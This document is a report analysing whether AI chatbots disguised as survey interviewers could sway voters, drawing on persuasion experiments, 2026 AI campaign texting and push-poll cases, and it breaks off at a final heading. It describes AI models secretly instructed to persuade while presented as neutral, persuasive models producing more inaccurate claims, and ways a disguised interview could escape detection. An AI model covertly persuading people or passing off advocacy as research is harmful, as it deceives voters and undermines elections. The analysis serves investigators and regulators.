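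Training a model to persuade also made it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and sent participants the reply with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. They estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds only 1.6 points. A sponsor therefore does not need the largest model or an AI company's permission. Even the companies' own models rarely refused to argue for the assigned side; Chen and colleagues recorded one refusal in thousands of conversations.

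Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. In the UK study, some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in later tests also personal details such as age and party. This increased the effect by an average of 0.4 points and never by more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some models not to adapt to what people said. They found no significant difference in intended votes, but with only about 260 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one.

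These results weaken one of the main worries about disguised AI interviews, that the interviewer would use a respondent's own answers to persuade them. But the UK models without a personal profile still replied to everything the participant typed. The experiment shows that a profile adds little to a conversation's persuasive effect, but not how much that effect depends on tailoring replies to what the participant types. A sponsor could still use the answers to choose whom to contact again.

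### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, using an AI model that could search the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

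"It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation is that a model told to supply many facts runs short of good ones and adds weaker claims.

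Participants did not seem to notice when claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers barely correlated with the proportion of inaccurate claims (0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

A disguised AI interview could therefore spread false claims that no person wrote. Its sponsor might honestly deny having asked for a smear, whereas the sponsor of a human push poll has to put the smear in the script. Investigators should also not treat a lack of complaints as a sign that the interviewer told the truth.

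### What participants knew about the AI's aim

How far these results apply to a disguised interview depends on what the participants thought was happening. In the UK study, the consent form stated that participants might talk to an AI model, and the researchers debriefed them at the end. Neither that study's paper nor the main text of Chen and colleagues' paper reports whether participants knew in advance that the AI would take a side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

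The American election experiment came closest to disguising its purpose. According to the supplement to Lin and colleagues' paper, the researchers told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. They disclosed only in the debriefing that the AI had been instructed to persuade. Nature Asia (2025), by contrast, reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The supplement deserves more weight because the researchers wrote it and it describes the procedure in detail. Many participants presumably worked out the aim anyway once the AI began to praise one candidate.

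This experiment shows that an AI can shift voting intentions after researchers introduce it as neutral. But every participant received the same introduction, so the experiment can't show whether an honest introduction would have reduced the effect.

The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* has a similar limitation, because its instructions to the chatbot changed both the sales effort and the concealment. The two experiments make it plausible that a disguised AI interview would persuade people, but they do not measure how much the disguise adds to the effect.

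Disguising persuasion as research may make it more effective, because people who recognise an influence attempt use what they know about such attempts, their persuasion knowledge, to resist it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. Participants found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable than informational outreach, and a greater threat to their freedom to form opinions. Those in the United Kingdom were also less willing to take part in it, but the study did not find this in the United States. Nobody in the study had an actual conversation, so the results suggest why a sponsor might want a disguise but do not show that disguise changes more minds.

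### When the AI has to ask questions

Posing as an interviewer also leaves the AI less time to argue, because it has to ask questions. In Chen and colleagues' second survey, the median participant typed 68 words and the median chatbot typed 757, and a conversation with those proportions would hardly look like an interview.

One of the eight sets of instructions in the UK study resembled deep canvassing, with the model drawing out the participant's views before making its arguments. This was significantly less persuasive than simply telling the model to persuade, even though human deep canvassers have changed attitudes in ways that lasted for months. Text chats with a machine may lack whatever makes the method work in person.

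However, asking questions probably does not remove the effect. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited an AI to short, slow replies, it still moved ratings by roughly ten points. Most human persuaders in that experiment said they relied more on stories, values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These persuaders also changed opinions, though no more than the others did.

Speaking time would further limit a telephone interview, because six replies of 294 words would take nearly twelve minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. Few respondents would listen to that much from someone who claimed to want their opinion. An AI therefore has less of a speed advantage on the phone than in text, and its effect may be closer to that of a skilled human caller. However, Frantzi and colleagues found that spoken conversations moved opinions, so a telephone interview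 could still persuade respondents.

### A range for a disguised AI interview

Chen and colleagues' advertisement can help estimate what the survey results would mean in conditions closer to a real campaign. It lasted about a minute or less, similar to the attack in a push poll, and raised support for a policy by 13.5 points. Contact from real campaigns late in a general election has an average effect close to zero. Much of the difference must come from the setting, since survey participants agree to pay attention, hear no reply from the other side and give their opinion immediately afterwards.

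If the setting exaggerates the effects of advertisements and AI conversations by about the same factor, the ratio between them should still hold in a campaign. AI conversations had 1.5 times the effect of advertisements on one issue and 2.3 times on the other, so doubling the estimates for a scripted push poll is a reasonable start. Having to ask questions would make the AI less persuasive, and posing as a survey might make it more so. Without evidence on the size of either effect, the simplest assumption is that they cancel out.

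| Setting | Scripted push poll, in points | Disguised AI interview, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| General election, months ahead | 0 to 3, mostly gone by election day | 0 to 6, mostly gone by election day |
| Primary | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Ballot measure | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 |
| Worst case | 5 | 10 |

The first row is the best supported, because the American election experiment found gains of 1.4 and 2.1 points among people who had just finished the chat. The other rows depend more on the assumption that the ratio carries over. Effects may be larger outside the United States, since the gains in Canada, in a general election, were 5 and 7 points.

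All of these estimates apply to people who complete a conversation of around ten minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also pointed out that the participants in these studies had volunteered, and that nobody measured actual votes. Someone who answers an unexpected call has not volunteered, and may hang up before the AI makes its first argument.

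### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign voters to a neutral AI interview, an AI conversation openly presented as persuasion, AI persuasion disguised as an interview, or no contact. The open and disguised versions should use the same model and arguments, so that only the presentation differs.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Neutral interview against no contact | The effect of the questions and of any leaning in the model |
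| Disguised interview against neutral interview | The effect of the instruction to persuade |
| Disguised interview against open persuasion | The effect of the disguise |
| Disguised interview against no contact | The total effect of the campaign |

The researchers would measure opinions in a separate survey under another organisation's name, as Kalla and Broockman did when they studied Working America's canvassing. Otherwise people might give the answers they thought the interviewer wanted. Voters would join that survey before the experiment and answer it again after a week, after a month and just before the vote. The survey should also record who stops answering, since fake interviews might make people refuse real ones.

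People who are told that an interview is meant to persuade them may hang up sooner, and those who stay may be unusually open to persuasion. Researchers should therefore compare everyone they assigned to the open and disguised groups, including those who hung up. If the neutral and disguised interviews share an opening, researchers can more fairly compare the people who were still talking when the two versions began to differ.

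If about half of voters hold the opinion in question, the experiment would need roughly 9,800 people in each group to answer the later survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand could reduce that number by more than half, because most people's votes are predictable from what they said earlier. People who hang up would raise it again by diluting the average effect.

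The ethical problem is harder to solve than the statistical one. Researchers could limit the harm by using only claims they had checked, choosing an issue that is not about to go to a vote, and arguing for each side equally often. But they would still have to deceive participants and wait until after the last survey to debrief them. Ethics boards are likely to be wary after the University of Zurich's experiment with undisclosed AI comments on Reddit.

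Comparing a neutral interview with no contact requires no deception. A survey firm that already uses AI interviewers could skip calling a random part of its sample and later have another firm ask both groups for their opinions. That would show whether honest AI interviews also change the opinions they are meant to record, as the supposedly neutral system did in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment.

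## Estimating reach, cost and votes moved

The estimates for a disguised AI interview apply to people who talk to an AI for around ten minutes, and most of the people a campaign contacts never do. To turn those estimates into votes, an investigator can multiply five numbers:

*Votes gained = people contacted × share who reply × share of repliers who converse at length × persuasion effect × share of the effect left on voting day*

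For example, suppose a campaign texts a million people, 7% of them reply, and 15% of those who reply have a long conversation. That makes 10,500 long conversations. If they raise support for a candidate by three percentage points, and 80% of that effect lasts until the vote, the campaign gains 252 votes. The cost per vote is the campaign's total cost divided by 252. This calculation assumes that everyone who has a long conversation votes, so it overestimates the votes gained when many of them don't.

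Evidence on the first three numbers comes mainly from American campaigns that used AI chatbots to text voters in 2026. Those chatbots spoke openly for a candidate or cause, so their results show how many people will talk to an AI that does not pose as a researcher.

### AI campaign texting in 2026

The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election of 7 April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee, worked with the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, and a chatbot answered those who replied. The committee told reporters that more than 1.1 million people had received texts and over 10,000 had responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News also reported more than 10,000 conversations, in less than three weeks.

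An online aggregator gives more exact figures of 1,172,587 voters texted, 21,316 conversations and a cost of about $84,000. Neither press report mentions a cost, and "over 10,000" would be an odd way to describe 21,316, so the higher count is best treated as an upper estimate. The response rate was about 0.9% on the press figures and 1.8% on the aggregator's.

The texts did not hide the AI. One quoted by Wisconsin Public Radio introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and invited questions about the record of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. The quoted part does not name Defend Our Courts, and neither press report makes clear whether the rest of the message did. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI in the first text but leaves the decision to them, though some states now require it.

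Another company, Vector Political, reports similar results. One of its partners told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so 0.5% to 2% of people get that far (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). By July 2026, the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.

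These numbers come from companies with something to sell, but an academic test found nearly the same rate. Chen, Kalla and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. About one person in a hundred is a reasonable starting estimate for an open approach by text or online advertisement.

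NPR reported that Convos had worked on ten campaigns in 2025 and on roughly 50 more by July 2026. At the end of October, CBS News reported that a growing number of midterm campaigns were experimenting with such systems, which can hold thousands of conversations a day. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

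Human campaigners can reach as many people as AI can. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reports 661,330 attempts to reach voters at the door or by phone before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, and more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations. This means 3.9% of attempts led to a conversation, at least twice the rate for the AI texts a year later. The AI's advantage was probably lower labour costs, but confirming this would require the party's cost per conversation.

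### Votes and margins in Wisconsin

At $84,000 for 21,316 conversations, each conversation cost $3.94. The table shows what the campaign would have gained at three net effects. The net effect is the persuasion effect that remains on voting day, averaged over everyone who conversed. The table also shows results for the lower press count, assuming the same total cost.

| Net effect | Votes gained, 21,316 conversations | Cost per vote | Votes gained, 10,000 conversations | Cost per vote |
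|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 213 | $394 | 100 | $840 |
| 3 points | 639 | $131 | 300 | $280 |
| 10 points | 2,132 | $39 | 1,000 | $84 |

The one-point row is probably the most realistic. Wisconsin Public Radio counts people who "responded", while Deseret News calls a similar number "conversations", so many of these exchanges may have been a single message. Some replies to any mass text are requests to stop, as Convos's chief executive acknowledges in Carroll (2026), *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*. If only 10% to 20% of the 21,316 people had a long exchange, as at Vector Political, and short exchanges changed no votes, even the worst-case effect of ten points would have gained about 210 to 430 votes.

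Taylor won by about 20 points. About 1.5 million people voted (Pirlot, 2026, *Voter turnout in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*), so the margin was roughly 300,000 votes. Even if the texts had a ten-point effect, the campaign would have gained less than 1% of that margin from them. Taylor's victory is therefore no evidence that the texts worked, and neither press report mentions a comparison group that could show whether they did.

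A closer election is a better test of the danger. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by fewer than 30,000 votes, less than one percentage point (Fortune, 2025). Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 15,000 switches would have reversed the result. At a 1.8% conversation rate and a net effect of ten points, a sponsor would have to text more than eight million people to switch that many, but Wisconsin has only about six million residents. The texts would cost about $590,000, which a serious campaign could afford.

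Such a campaign could still decide an extremely close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, and would have lost if 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore. With 21,316 conversations, a net effect of 1.3 points would be enough to switch that many votes.

### Comparing the cost with advertising

The cost per vote can be high even when the cost per conversation is low. In the 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat without payment, and 55 people typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model, which is close to the Wisconsin figure. Offering $1 lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific lowered it to $2.39.

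The researchers then assumed that each conversation would have the effect they had measured in a survey experiment, where support for a policy rose by about 13 points immediately and was still about five points higher a month later. Using the five-point effect, they estimated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for YouTube video ads.

That result depends on treating the two methods differently. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for the video, which they call conservative, but assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. If both kept 14%, the video would cost about $7 per vote and the chatbot between $340 and $530.

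The experts were asked only about video, so the 14% figure may be wrong for conversations. Still, there is little reason to think that a chatbot would be as persuasive outside a survey as in one. The researchers noticed that participants recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those recruited through Meta. Regulators should not assume that AI conversations win votes more cheaply than ordinary advertising.

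### Changing one number at a time

The table shows which inputs matter most in this section's first example, where contacting a million people gained 252 votes. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Factor | Starting value | Low value | Votes gained | High value | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reply | 7% | 1% | 36 | 20% | 720 |
| Share of repliers who converse at length | 15% | 10% | 168 | 20% | 336 |
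| Persuasion effect | 3 points | 0 points | 0 | 10 points | 840 |
| Share of the effect left on voting day | 80% | 15% | 47 | 100% | 315 |

The low reply rate is close to the press figures from Wisconsin. The high rate, 20%, comes from *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), in which Convos's co-founder Andrew Missey uses 20,000 replies to 100,000 texts as an illustration. He gives no data to support it, so 20% is a generous upper limit.

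The low value in the last row is the share of the effect that remained after five to ten months in the comparison with human persuaders. The starting value assumes that the effect fades at a steady rate to about 40% after a month, as in the UK study, which would leave about 80% after a week. But it may fade faster in the first few days.

The persuasion effect and the reply rate affect the estimate most. With every number at its high value, the campaign gains 4,000 votes from a million people. An investigator who obtains a sponsor's records should look for the number of completed conversations, because the number of texts or calls alone is a poor guide to how many votes the campaign could have moved.

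### What a survey disguise would have to achieve

The main reason to doubt the danger is that few people want to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, said it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside an experiment (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*). The 1% conversation rate supports his claim.

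*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest field experiment on secret AI persuasion. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose AI assistant. For some of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The researchers paid participants to use the assistant and added features that encouraged talk about the economy, yet basic income never came up for 40% of this group. Eight weeks of secret persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). In another group, one openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21 points.

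A disguised AI interview could avoid this obstacle, because the interviewer chooses the subject instead of waiting for it to come up. Calling the conversation a survey may also attract people who would ignore a candidate's chatbot but are glad to give their opinion, particularly if they think a university wants it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which university-sponsored surveys tended to get more responses than others.

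Other evidence suggests a smaller advantage. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, describing campaign outreach as persuasive lowered interest in taking part by only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and saying that people would be talking to an AI made almost no difference. However, both descriptions named a campaign, so the experiment does not show how many more people would agree to a survey.

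If a sponsor contacts the whole electorate and every vote it gains comes from the opponent, the largest winning margin it can reverse is twice the share of people who converse, multiplied by the net effect. The table gives this margin in percentage points, so readers can calculate how much the disguise would have to help to reverse a given margin.

| Share of people contacted who converse | Net effect of 1 point | 3 points | 6 points | 10 points |
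|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 9% | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 1.80 |

The 9% row is probably optimistic for a telephone survey. *Agile Political Texting*, a guide from the vendor EZ Texting, cites a Pew Research Center finding that eight in ten Americans do not answer calls from unknown numbers. In Leybzon and colleagues' trial, 30 of the 70 paid panel members who answered finished the survey. Even if the two in ten Americans who do answer finished at that rate, almost 9% of the people called would complete an interview.

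A disguise would have to raise the conversation rate from 1% to almost 5% to reverse a margin like Trump's in Wisconsin, even with the worst-case effect of ten points. With an effect of two points, the top of the range for the last two months of a general election, more than 20% of the electorate would have to complete an interview. No available evidence suggests that a disguise could achieve that. A disguise could make a campaign several times more dangerous and still not enable it to change the result of most general elections.

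The disguise may also reduce what each conversation achieves. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per secretly persuasive conversation, compared with 212 when it persuaded openly. The secret version's low exposure rate does not fully explain its weak result, since the effect was only about two points even among the people it reached. Participants also rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the unmodified assistant. The sponsor of a disguised interview would face a similar trade-off, because arguing gently may change few minds but arguing at length may reveal the interview's purpose.

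Unlike people answering a fake survey, these participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The experiment also tested text more than speech, and campaigns may soon move to the telephone. In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, April 2026), a Republican operative said that AI agents would phone voters to persuade them. Such calls could have different response rates and costs from texts, so officials should replace the figures above as soon as better ones appear.

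### Primaries, local votes and ballot measures

The risk is greater in primaries and ballot measures, where the estimated effect of a disguised AI interview is as high as six points. If 9% of the electorate completed an interview, a six-point effect could reverse a margin of about one percentage point. At the usual 1% conversation rate, it could reverse a margin of only 0.12 points.

The number of conversations shrinks along with the number of voters, so a small electorate does not in itself make persuasion easier. In a town where 10,000 people vote, a 1% conversation rate gives 100 conversations. A six-point effect then gains six votes, enough to reverse a margin of at most 12. At a 9% rate the limit is 108 votes, a plausible margin in a town.

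The larger difference is who can afford it. At the Wisconsin rate of about seven cents a text, contacting 10,000 people costs roughly $700, plus the cost of setting up the system. A developer who wants a zoning measure to pass could pay for this without a party, a large donor or a professional campaign. A small place is also less likely to have its own pollsters and political reporters, who might notice that a survey is meant to persuade.

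Low turnout reduces the sponsor's gains, since a conversation with someone who doesn't vote wins no votes. Turnout in Wisconsin's Supreme Court elections fell from nearly 2.4 million in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. In a primary with several candidates, a voter who abandons the attacked candidate may also switch to someone other than the sponsor's candidate, which changes the margin between the attacked candidate and the sponsor's by one vote instead of two. Even so, an official who has time to investigate only one suspicious survey should usually choose one before a close ballot measure rather than one before a presidential election.

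### The cost to honest surveys

A disguised campaign would affect many more people than it persuades. In the first example, the sponsor contacts nearly 4,000 people for every vote it gains. If those people come to suspect that surveys are a trick, some may refuse the real surveys that public agencies, medical researchers and companies depend on.

No study appears to have measured this for a fake survey, but the loss of survey responses after the 2008 canvassing in Wisconsin suggests a similar effect. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, persuasive intent increased people's intention to avoid future campaign contact by 0.42 points in the United States and 0.56 in the United Kingdom, on the seven-point scale. The use of AI increased it by 0.38 and 0.50 points. These answers were about campaigns, and people may not become annoyed with researchers too unless a campaign has posed as researchers.

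Political texting shows how overuse can make a way of reaching people less effective. Jessica Alter, who chairs the nonprofit Tech for Campaigns, told NPR that texts worked until campaigns abused them. A voter in Cleveland who received up to five a day said, "You really can't tell who they're coming from." iPhones can now filter such messages out of the main inbox, and may filter out honest survey invitations too. Carroll, whose company sells AI texting, warns that people who receive repetitive or misleading messages may disengage entirely.

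A fall in participation does the most damage when it is uneven. Suppose voters are evenly split between two candidates, and a disguised campaign deters one in ten of one candidate's supporters who would otherwise have answered polls. Honest polls would then show that candidate losing about 47% to 53%. This error is larger than almost any change in the vote that the campaign itself could plausibly cause. Pollsters can correct part of it by adjusting their samples to match the known make-up of the electorate, but only if they know which groups have stopped answering.

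Exposing a fake survey could also add to the damage, since people who never received it would learn of the practice and might stop answering real surveys. An official who issues a public warning should therefore explain how to check whether a survey is real.

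## Deciding whether an interview is research or persuasion

Voters and reporters usually judge whether a survey is real by a few outward signs. According to the Insights Association, push poll calls last 30 to 60 seconds and include only a few questions, none about demographic details such as age. The callers reach many thousands of people and may hide or invent their organisation's name. AAPOR adds that the questions all concern one candidate or issue, usually in strongly negative terms, and that callers become evasive when asked about the survey. A lack of reported results also raises suspicion.

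Most of these signs follow from the cost of human callers, so a disguised AI interview may not show them.

| Traditional sign | Why a disguised AI interview may not show it |
|---|---|
| Call of 30 to 60 seconds | A ten-minute conversation costs little more and may persuade better |
| Few questions | The interviewer can ask dozens, many of them neutral |
| No demographic questions | The questions are cheap to ask, and the answers are useful to a campaign |
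| No named organisation | The sponsor can set up a plausible research name and website |
| No results | Software can turn the transcripts into tables and a report |
| Thousands of people called | The sponsor still has to reach many people, except in a small electorate |

Some of these signs also appear in honest polls. AAPOR expects interviewers to name the call centre but accepts that they often don't name the client, because doing so could bias the answers. Unpublished results are also weak evidence of persuasion. A pollster writes in the Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010) that campaigns tend to treat their internal polls "as state secrets".

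The number of people called is the most useful of the old signs, but it fails where there are few voters. AAPOR gives 400 to 1,500 interviews as the typical range for a legitimate survey. A disguised campaign that interviewed 9% of a town's 10,000 voters would hold 900 conversations, well within that range.

### What convinced the regulator in Maine

A case from Maine shows what evidence can settle whether an interview is research or persuasion, and how much of that evidence would still count if an AI had done the interviewing. In September 2020, the Lincoln County Democratic Committee complained that callers who said they were doing "public opinion research" were spreading misinformation about a state Senate candidate. The state's ethics commission found that the Senate Republican caucus had organised the calls through two political action committees. The caucus said it was testing messages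 and finding out which races were close.

The Maine Ethics Commission's staff memo *Polling in State Senate Races* (2021) sets out the evidence for that explanation. The callers sought about 200 people in each of 14 districts, roughly two months before the election. In nine districts they read a positive statement about the Republican and a negative one about the Democrat, but in the other five they asked only neutral questions. Emails from the time called the work "polling". The caucus also said the results had led it to double its radio spending on one candidate, cut spending on another, and concentrate on Republican voters in a third race.

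The commissioners voted 5–0 to end the inquiry, according to the Maine Ethics Commission's *Minutes of the March 31, 2021 Meeting* (2021). One of them, Dennis Marble, had at first believed the calls were a push poll. The chair, William Lee, said the callers' use of a false name was a red flag, and agreed that some questions were meant to push voters in one direction.

The staff and commissioners gave considerable weight to the collection and tabulation of the answers. The staff asked why anyone would have compiled these documents for a mere push poll. That was a reasonable argument in 2021, but an AI system can now compile the same documents at almost no cost, whatever the sponsor's purpose.

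Other evidence would still support the conclusion that the interviews were research. A sponsor who wants to change votes has little reason to call only 200 people in a district, or to pay for neutral questions in five of the districts. The caucus also paid a lot to reach few people, which probably means it wanted information. It spent $53,250, or about $19 for each person it set out to interview, while the AI texting campaign in Wisconsin paid around $4 per conversation.

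### A revised test

The six questions below replace the old signs. An outsider may be able to answer the earlier ones, but the later ones usually require the sponsor's records.

| Question | Suggests research | Suggests persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who pays, and what do they gain if opinions move? | The sponsor needs an accurate answer | The sponsor gains from each changed opinion |
| 2. Is the number of interviews larger than measurement needs? | A planned sample, after which interviewing stops | Interviews with everyone who can be reached |
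| 3. Are the claims balanced or randomised? | Both sides, or different claims for different people | The same side's best claims for everyone |
| 4. Does the interviewer argue back? | It asks for reasons and accepts them | It answers objections and tries again |
| 5. Do its instructions reward opinion change? | They reward complete, accurate answers | They set a preferred opinion as the goal |
| 6. Who uses the answers, and for what? | Analysts, for decisions with a date and a record | Nobody, or canvassers who want names |

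Nearly every campaign that pays for a poll wants to win, so a sponsor's interest in the outcome does not prove that an interview is persuasion. Knowing the sponsor mainly helps an investigator decide which direction of bias to look for. The sponsor may be hard to identify. In Maine, for example, two committees paid a consulting firm, which used a telephone company to make the calls, and the people who answered heard none of these names.

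The number of interviews is easier to judge, because larger samples soon add little precision. A random sample of about 1,000 people gives a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points. The margin is one point with 10,000 people and 0.3 points with 100,000. Few campaigns would change a decision because they knew their support to within 0.3 points instead of one, so the extra precision doesn't adequately explain why a sponsor would pay for 100,000 interviews.

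A large number of interviews can have an honest explanation. A sponsor may want separate results for 100 districts, with 1,000 interviews in each, or may be comparing many messages. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews were openly research. A researcher with such a reason should have a plan made before the interviews began and results detailed enough to justify the number. In a small town, the share of voters interviewed is more informative than the total. Investigators should also ask whether the calls stopped once the sample was complete.

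Equal treatment of the candidates is a weaker clue than it seems. Pollsters quoted in Roll Call's *Please Don’t Call It a Push Poll* said that such balance is subjective and sometimes undesirable, because every message a respondent hears affects the later answers. Randomising the messages is one way to deal with this, and it helps a researcher find out which message works, whereas a persuader would rather give everyone the strongest one. A lack of randomisation proves little, however, since the Maine callers used a fixed script in each district.

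The clearest sign of persuasion in the conversation itself is an AI interviewer that argues with the respondent. Suppose a respondent opposes a zoning measure because of the traffic it would bring. A researcher wants to know that reason, and may ask how much traffic matters compared with rents. An interviewer that replies with evidence that traffic will not increase, then asks whether the respondent still objects, is trying to change the answer. The exception is an experiment on persuasion, such as those that measured the effects of AI conversations, where participants agree to take part in a study and researchers limit the sample. An interviewer can also persuade by putting claims into its questions, so a transcript with no arguing should still be checked for such claims.

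An interview is persuasion if the model has written instructions to change opinions. Neutral instructions don't prove that it is research, because the operator may have trained the model to persuade, or may use a second program to choose the most persuasive reply, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did. The contract is also worth checking, since a vendor whose fee depends on how many people change their minds has an incentive to persuade. If neither the instructions nor the training favours a side and opinions still move, as they did with the supposedly neutral system that Frantzi and colleagues tested, the interview is flawed research that the operator should fix, rather than a disguised campaign.

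Finally, investigators should ask what decisions anyone made because of the answers, and when. A report that nobody opened is poor evidence of research. A list of named respondents, sorted by how easily a canvasser might persuade them, suggests that the interviews were the first stage of a campaign.

Some answers matter more than others. Unless the project is an experiment of the kind just described, an interviewer that argues for a side or has instructions to move opinion is persuading, however good its data are. If neither is true, the number of interviews and how the responses are used matter most. A small survey that led to real decisions is probably research, even if its questions were unfair, while a very large one with no plan and no use for its results is probably persuasion. If the sponsor refuses to produce any records, an official may have to leave the question open, and should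 say so publicly rather than guess.

### The "Lucy" survey in Alabama

In September 2026, voters in Alabama's House District 4 received text messages from "Lucy" at the "Voter Opinion Center" linking to a 24-question online survey. Nearly everything known about the survey comes from the campaign of Hanu Karlapalem, the Democratic nominee. Alabama Politics published the campaign's statement as *Karlapalem Campaign Files Formal Complaint Over Deceptive “Push Poll” Targeting HD4 Voters* (2026). The survey began with neutral questions about the candidates. It then praised the Republican incumbent, Parker Moore, made hostile statements about Karlapalem, and asked again how people would vote.

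On 5 October, Newman (2026), in *North Alabama candidate files complaint over campaign poll*, reported that a House candidate had accused an opponent of breaking campaign finance law and wanted an investigation before election day. The candidate, Karlapalem, called the survey "a textbook push poll" and filed a complaint with Alabama's Secretary of State. The campaign pointed out that the survey used an unbranded SurveyMonkey account and a web address that concealed its owner. It described the hostile statements as lies but did not quote them in its public account. By early December, no reply from Moore and no ruling had come to light.

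The reported design fits a message test at least as well as a push poll. The Maine survey contained "more or less likely" questions and its sponsor used the results, which counts against Karlapalem's argument that nobody pays for such questions unless the goal is to move votes. Asking about the vote again is also normal in message tests. The Monmouth pollster was asked three times when taking one as a respondent, and calls this repetition a key characteristic of such polls. The pollster judged that survey's practices sound even though it described one party's candidates with slightly more "zing".

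We can't decide the Alabama case without knowing how many people received the texts and what the sponsor did with the answers, and both facts are missing. The timing fits either research or persuasion. Like the Maine calls, the texts went out about two months before the election, early enough to guide later advertising. But absentee voting was starting when the campaign complained, so any voters the survey swayed could have cast their ballots right away. The false name was wrong in either case, because it prevented voters from checking who was asking.

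Nothing in the complaint suggests that an AI ran the survey. An online form with fixed questions cannot respond to people's answers with counterarguments, so one of the most informative questions in the revised test does not help here. An AI interview would have left more evidence to examine, if someone had kept the transcripts.

### The survey about Danica Roem

The dispute over a 2017 survey in Virginia is easier to resolve because the sponsor released it. Danica Roem, a transgender Democrat, was running for the House of Delegates against Bob Marshall, a conservative Republican. Roem reported an "anti-transgender robo push poll", and a scratchy recording of one call appeared online.

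According to Roll Call, the calls were a poll of 341 likely voters that Revily conducted on 9–11 October for the American Principles Project, a conservative group. The poll began with questions about turnout, the president, the governor and the race, in which Marshall led 46% to 44%. In six questions, Revily then attributed policy positions to Roem and asked whether each made the respondent more or less likely to support her. The group published those six questions and their results on 16 October, and later gave the whole survey to reporters.

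The best argument that this was research is that the poll was small. Between 10,000 and 35,000 people had voted in Marshall's recent races, so it reached only about 1% to 3% of a likely electorate. Even if it had shifted votes by five points, the worst-case effect for a scripted push poll, it would have changed about 17 votes. Its margin of error was a little over five points, which is adequate for an inexpensive test of messages.

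Roll Call also argues that calls to Roem's supporters make the poll look more legitimate, since a group trying to stir up conservatives would not have called Democrats. This argument is less convincing, because some push polls target the opponent's supporters.

All six policy questions were about Roem, and a respondent could reasonably have found them hostile. Publishing the results also spread the claims far beyond the 341 people in the sample, but this was open advocacy in the group's own name, which critics could answer. On the available evidence, the calls were a one-sided message test. If an AI interviewer had argued with those 341 people about their replies, the calls would have been persuasion, though too few to matter much in the election.

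### A campaign chatbot that says it is listening

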